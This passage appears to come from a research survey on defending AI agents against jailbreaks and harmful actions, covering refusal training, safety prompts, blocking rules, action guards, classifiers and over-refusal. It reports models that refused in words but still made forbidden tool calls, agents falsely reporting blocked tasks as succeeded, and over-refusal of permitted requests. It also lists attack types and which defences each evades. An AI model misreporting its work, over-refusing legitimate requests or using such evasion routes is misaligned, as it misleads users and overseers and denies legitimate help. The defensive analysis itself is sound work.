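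r(τ) = r_c(τ) × r_s(τ), where r_s(τ) = ∏ₜ 1[(sₜ, aₜ) ∉ H]

Here r_c measures how much of the task the agent completed, from 0 to 1. The safety term r_s is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 if it does so even once. An agent that triggers the hazard and then cleans up therefore scores zero, even though it would pass a check of the computer's final state.

The researchers then trained the model on different mixtures, using the same number of steps for each. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each version completed on OSWorld, a standard benchmark of desktop work, and how often it avoided harm on OS-Blind, where harmless instructions lead towards harm.

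| Training examples | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Capability only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Capability and risk handling | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Capability and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Capability and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then further training on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

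The refusal examples made up 3% of the full mixture and produced most of the gain. Removing them cut the number of OS-Blind's 300 tasks that ended without harm from 199 to 39. Kang and colleagues suggest that training aimed at finishing tasks had given the original model no examples of when to stop, but they do not conclude that it was unable to refuse. Their explanation fits the tendency towards completing tasks that Shayegani and colleagues found in larger agents.

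Kang and colleagues warn that their avoidance figure is 100 minus the attack success rate, so an agent that fails by accident counts the same as one that spots the danger. Accidental failure probably doesn't explain the gain, because the original model was the worst at ordinary tasks and still did harm in 95% of OS-Blind. But every instruction in OS-Blind is harmless, so the trained agent may sometimes have left legitimate work undone by refusing when it could have continued safely. The steady OSWorld score shows that the agent did not start refusing ordinary tasks, but those tasks contain no planted hazards. Neither benchmark measures how often the agent completes a legitimate task that does contain one.

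The measured loss of capability was small as long as the number of refusals was small. Adding the refusal examples to capability training lowered the OSWorld score by about half a point, well within noise. Replacing the risk-handling examples with more refusals left the score 6.5 points below that of the full mixture, and the agent avoided no more harm. Further training on ordinary tasks then raised the OSWorld score by 4.5 points, but the agent passed about six fewer OS-Blind tasks. The drop in safety was small enough to reassure developers who want to keep improving an agent after safety training, although the additional training was limited.

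The researchers combine the two scores, C for ordinary tasks and A for avoidance, in a harmonic mean, H = 2CA / (C + A). Their final agent scores 58.8, against 37.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude completed more ordinary tasks than that agent (62.9%), and its H is lower only because it avoided harm in just 27.0% of OS-Blind. H is a poor guide to which agent a company should deploy, because A also rises when an agent fails by accident or refuses unnecessarily.

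This is indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because OS-Blind has no hostile user. It is unknown whether 81 examples would protect an agent against a person who keeps rewording a refused request.

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Changing the system prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. Cartagena and Teixeira compared three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to use the available tools to help. The safety prompt also told it to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and explain a refusal rather than proceed. The third encouraged tool use, telling the model to call tools first and use all of them. Gupta and colleagues tested three similar prompts. The table shows both sets of results as failure rates, so lower is better.

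| What the figures count | Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful scenarios with a forbidden tool call (Cartagena and Teixeira) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
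| Requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call (Gupta and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| | Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| | Command R7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |

The safety prompt helped every model. The gap between results with a model's best and worst prompts ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 57 for GPT-5.2, so a company that builds on GPT-5.2 can greatly affect its product's safety through its choice of prompt. A published safety score for such a model also means little unless the prompt is reported with it.

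Unlike the other models, DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use, because it used tools less, for reasons nobody has explained. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. In the runs where it used a tool, it still made a forbidden call 78% of the time, compared with 86% under the neutral prompt.

Much harm remained even with the safety prompt, and DeepSeek made a forbidden call in 62% of runs. In 219 runs with the prompt, a model refused in words but still made a forbidden call. These were about 5% of all runs with the prompt and roughly one in seven of those with a forbidden call. In the other runs with a forbidden call, the model either didn't refuse in words or also leaked data. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made only one forbidden call, so it may have looked at a record and stopped there.

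Each figure from Gupta and colleagues is based on at most 128 requests, so only the large differences mean much. For example, Mistral's fall from 25% to 23% with the safety prompt amounts to about one request.

Neither study shows how much legitimate work the safety prompt prevented. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 12 legitimate scenarios, but they used them to check whether their rules wrongly flagged ordinary tool calls, so a model that refused to help at all would have passed. A system prompt also can't protect an agent if the attacker controls its framework.

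### Blocking forbidden calls outside the model

A developer can also put fixed rules between the model and its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote five or six rules for each workplace, stating who may call which tool with which inputs, and which kinds of data to remove from the results. They ran every scenario with no rules, with rules that silently logged violations, and with rules that blocked forbidden calls and sent the model a denial.

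Blocking reduced leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data fell by 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for GLM-4.7. No model's rate of attempts changed by more than 4.5 points between the runs without rules and the runs with blocking, and the study could reliably detect only changes of 10 points or more.

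A blocked request can still count as a successful attack, because the study records a success when the model requests the action, before the rules have acted on it. Blocked requests never reach the patient records, however many the model makes.

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches harmful calls without changing the model's behaviour. I think their design doesn't fully support the claim about behaviour. A model learned of the rules only when one of its calls was denied, and a single forbidden call marked the whole run as unsafe, so a model that tried once and gave up scored the same as one that kept trying. Any deterrent effect would appear after the first denial, and they have only preliminary observations of what models did then. Some stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported that a blocked task had succeeded. These false reports harm honest users, who may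 believe that work is done when it isn't.

Blocking also left many leaks. The published rates average over all three settings, so the rate under blocking has to be estimated. If silent logging made no difference to leaks, blocking cut GLM's rate from about 67% to 36% and Claude's from about 13% to 7%, a reduction of roughly half for each model. The remaining leaks presumably came through calls that the rules allowed, in data that the redaction missed.

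The rules seem to block little useful work when they are specific. They flagged none of Claude's 648 legitimate runs. In one run they did flag, DeepSeek had to check a single logging setting, found it, and then requested the entire configuration as well. The user would have lost nothing if the rules had blocked that request. Across all models, the false alarm rate was under 2% with the neutral and safety prompts, but 7.7% when the prompt encouraged tool use. The larger drawback is probably the labour, since somebody who knows the field has to write the rules for each workplace.

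Rules of this kind check one call at a time, so they do not stop a harmful task split into permitted calls. Their great advantage against jailbreaks is that a pretext has no effect on them. They are strongest when the owner of the data enforces them. For example, a hospital can refuse a request for records from any agent, even one whose user has removed every other safeguard.

### Checking each action before it runs

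Nobody can list every forbidden action on the open web in advance, so a guard model has to judge each action. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,939 actions from 193 websites for training and testing such guards. Human annotators rated each action as safe, low risk or high risk. Following a link is safe, adding an item to a cart is low risk because the user can easily reverse it, and posting a public review or deleting an account is high risk. In the proposed system, the agent pauses at any action above the user's chosen risk threshold, and the user approves, rejects or changes the action.

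The leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training on the dataset raised the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 20% to 76%, so a little specialised training allowed it to outperform much larger general models. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low, because one dangerous action in twenty would still get through.

A long task gives a weak guard more chances to catch an attack. A guard that recognises 76% of high-risk actions would catch at least one of three 98.6% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because whatever makes one step look harmless often makes the next one look harmless too.

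*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) shows a gap between judging actions and protecting whole tasks. Its guard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. On 324 actions that people had labelled, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Gemini's published scores imply that it recognised about 70% of the unsafe actions and wrongly stopped about 4% of the allowed ones.

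They then put Gemini's guard in front of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on 45 desktop tasks. They had altered each task's environment so that a careless shortcut would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other entries the agent should keep.

| | Finished safely | Finished, but did damage | Stopped by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
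| Agent alone | 28 tasks | 17 tasks | – |
| Agent with guard | 28 tasks | 15 tasks | 2 tasks |

The guard turned one damaging run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had gone well without it. It recognised about 70% of unsafe actions in isolation, yet prevented the damage in only two of 17 tasks. This is partly because most of the unsafe actions in the first test came from a model that the researchers had told to propose something unsafe, and those were easier to spot than a tempting shortcut in an ordinary task. On actions taken from the altered tasks, Gemini was right only half the time. The situations that mislead an agent seem to mislead its guard as well. With 45 tasks, though, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

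Both systems address mistakes by an honest user's agent, and a user attempting a jailbreak could exploit their design. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan define an unsafe action as one with serious effects beyond what the task requires, so if the task is to spy on somebody, the necessary steps could count as allowed. WebGuard's final safeguard is the user's approval, which a hostile user will give. A developer who wants an action check to stop jailbreaks needs a guard that also judges the purpose of the task, and somebody other than the user to review what it flags.

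The alternative is to judge the series of actions as a whole, which is necessary for detecting a split task. General-purpose guard models are not yet good at this. Those in the AgentHazard test missed at least 73% of harmful tasks even when they were given every step. Kang and colleagues mention a more specialised monitor, ProjGuard, which tracks a computer-use agent's internal state over a trajectory and calls in a corrective module when it detects a risk. Anthropic reports the most striking result for a check on long sessions, on hacking tasks.

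### Classifiers and internal probes

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. Anthropic's stated reason, in its launch post, is that models of this class now present significant risks.

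The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages, according to the system card from Anthropic:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and picks out anything suspicious.
2. A separate language model examines what the probe has flagged. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited exchanges and varied them to imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. Automated attackers then generated new attacks, which Anthropic added to the training data. Anthropic gave the most weight to long agent tasks because these allow abuse on a large scale. Running the larger classifier only on traffic that the probe flags presumably saves money.

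In Anthropic's own apps, the request then passes to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the app notifies the user. For developers who call the model directly, the service blocks the request and returns a reason, unless they have chosen to allow the fallback to the weaker model. Anthropic has since described the same arrangement for biology, with Claude Opus 5 as the weaker model.

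Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguard on ExploitBench, in which an agent tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguard flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. The hacking tasks were undisguised, so the result shows that the safeguard detects this kind of work but is weaker evidence of how it handles jailbreaks. Anthropic concludes from separate tests by its own staff and outsiders that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

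A flag at turn 27 comes before most of the work on an exploit is done, because exploits take a long time to build and ExploitBench allows up to 300 turns. But an agent could copy and send a private file in far fewer turns. The delay may also help a user who splits a task into pieces and clears the conversation between them, as in DecompBench, because each piece could end before enough evidence has built up. Anthropic has not published a test of this.

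Handing a request to a weaker model limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 milestones in ExploitBench, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. So a hostile user who triggers the fallback still gets a capable model, though one with its own safeguards. The advantage of the fallback is that honest users flagged by mistake get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

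Anthropic expects its classifiers to flag many requests by mistake. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They are also meant to block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing, because Anthropic can't yet verify who is asking. They are meant to allow most low-risk work and all clearly benign work. But Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off in biology, where it thinks misuse could be catastrophic. It tells users that it is working to reduce the false positives.

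The misuse that these classifiers don't cover includes fraud, scams, solving CAPTCHAs, scraping websites, automated purchasing and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic says that separate classifiers handle some of these. A hostile user would want a browser agent to do several of them, so Fable 5's strongest published safeguard mostly protects against a different kind of misuse.

Anthropic has also proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how serious a successful jailbreak is. The score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the well-known Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

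### Over-refusal

Li and colleagues found that many of the agent-safety benchmarks they catalogued measure safety without measuring useful work, so an agent that refuses everything would do well on them. Anthropic's coding test, which sets harmful requests beside permitted ones, is a useful exception. Anthropic gives the model each request ten times inside Claude Code, without the additional classifiers. These are the results that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026:

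| Model | Harmful requests refused | Permitted requests helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused 16 percentage points more of the harmful requests than Sonnet 4.6, but it also failed to help with 8.5% of the permitted ones, up from 2.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one in 100 security-related requests were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests Sonnet 5 would refuse about 16 more of the 100 harmful ones than Sonnet 4.6, and fail to help with about 570 more of the 9,900 legitimate ones. The real number of legitimate requests affected is probably lower, because Anthropic chose permitted requests that look suspicious for its test. Still, a small rise in over-refusal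 can affect far more people than the matching gain in safety.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. Mythos 5 refused nearly as many harmful requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with almost all of the permitted ones. There were only 61 requests of each kind, so the two-point difference on harmful requests is about one request and the eight-point difference on permitted ones is about five. This may be because a more capable model is better at telling the two kinds apart, though Mythos Preview, also very capable, helped with the fewest permitted requests.

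Users of Fable 5 don't get the full benefit of that judgement, because classifiers are applied on top of it. The permitted requests in the coding test include testing websites for vulnerabilities and running tools that map a network. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block penetration testing, and they also stop much of the low-risk scanning. Anthropic has therefore moved part of the over-refusal from the model to the classifiers, where it can adjust how much is blocked without retraining.

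Sonnet 5 was much better than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing harmful coding requests, but not at refusing Anthropic's 112 harmful computer-use tasks, where it refused 84.7% and Sonnet 4.6 refused 84.8%. Mythos 5 refused 85.7%. The set included no permitted tasks, so how often these models wrongly refuse legitimate requests is unknown.

### Which defence addresses which attack

Few researchers have tested these defences against each kind of jailbreak on a working agent, so many entries in the table below are inferences from how a defence works. The table also includes defences from earlier sections, such as decoding a request before a guard checks it.

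| Attack | Defences that address it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Refusal training that includes agent tasks; safety wording in the system prompt | Requests that look like routine administration or data collection |
| False pretext or rewording | Rules outside the model, which ignore the user's reasons; classifiers trained on imitation jailbreaks | Harm that no rule foresaw, under a believable purpose |
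| Automated suffix | Refusal training and classifiers that include similar strings | A string optimised against the classifier itself |
| Falsified history | Removing the user's ability to write the start of a reply; rules outside the model | Invented earlier turns, and any model the attacker hosts |
| Encoding or hidden text | Decoding before checking; internal probes; checks on the final action | Content that the agent decodes and runs in a single step |
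| Task split into ordinary steps | Checks on the whole trajectory; monitoring that links sessions and accounts | Steps spread over new sessions, stolen accounts or several companies' models |
| Harmless instruction that leads to harm | Training on refusals and on safe ways to continue; checks on each action | Hazards that mislead the guard as well as the agent |
| Prompt injection | Limits on what the agent can reach; user approval of risky actions | Actions that look like part of the user's task |
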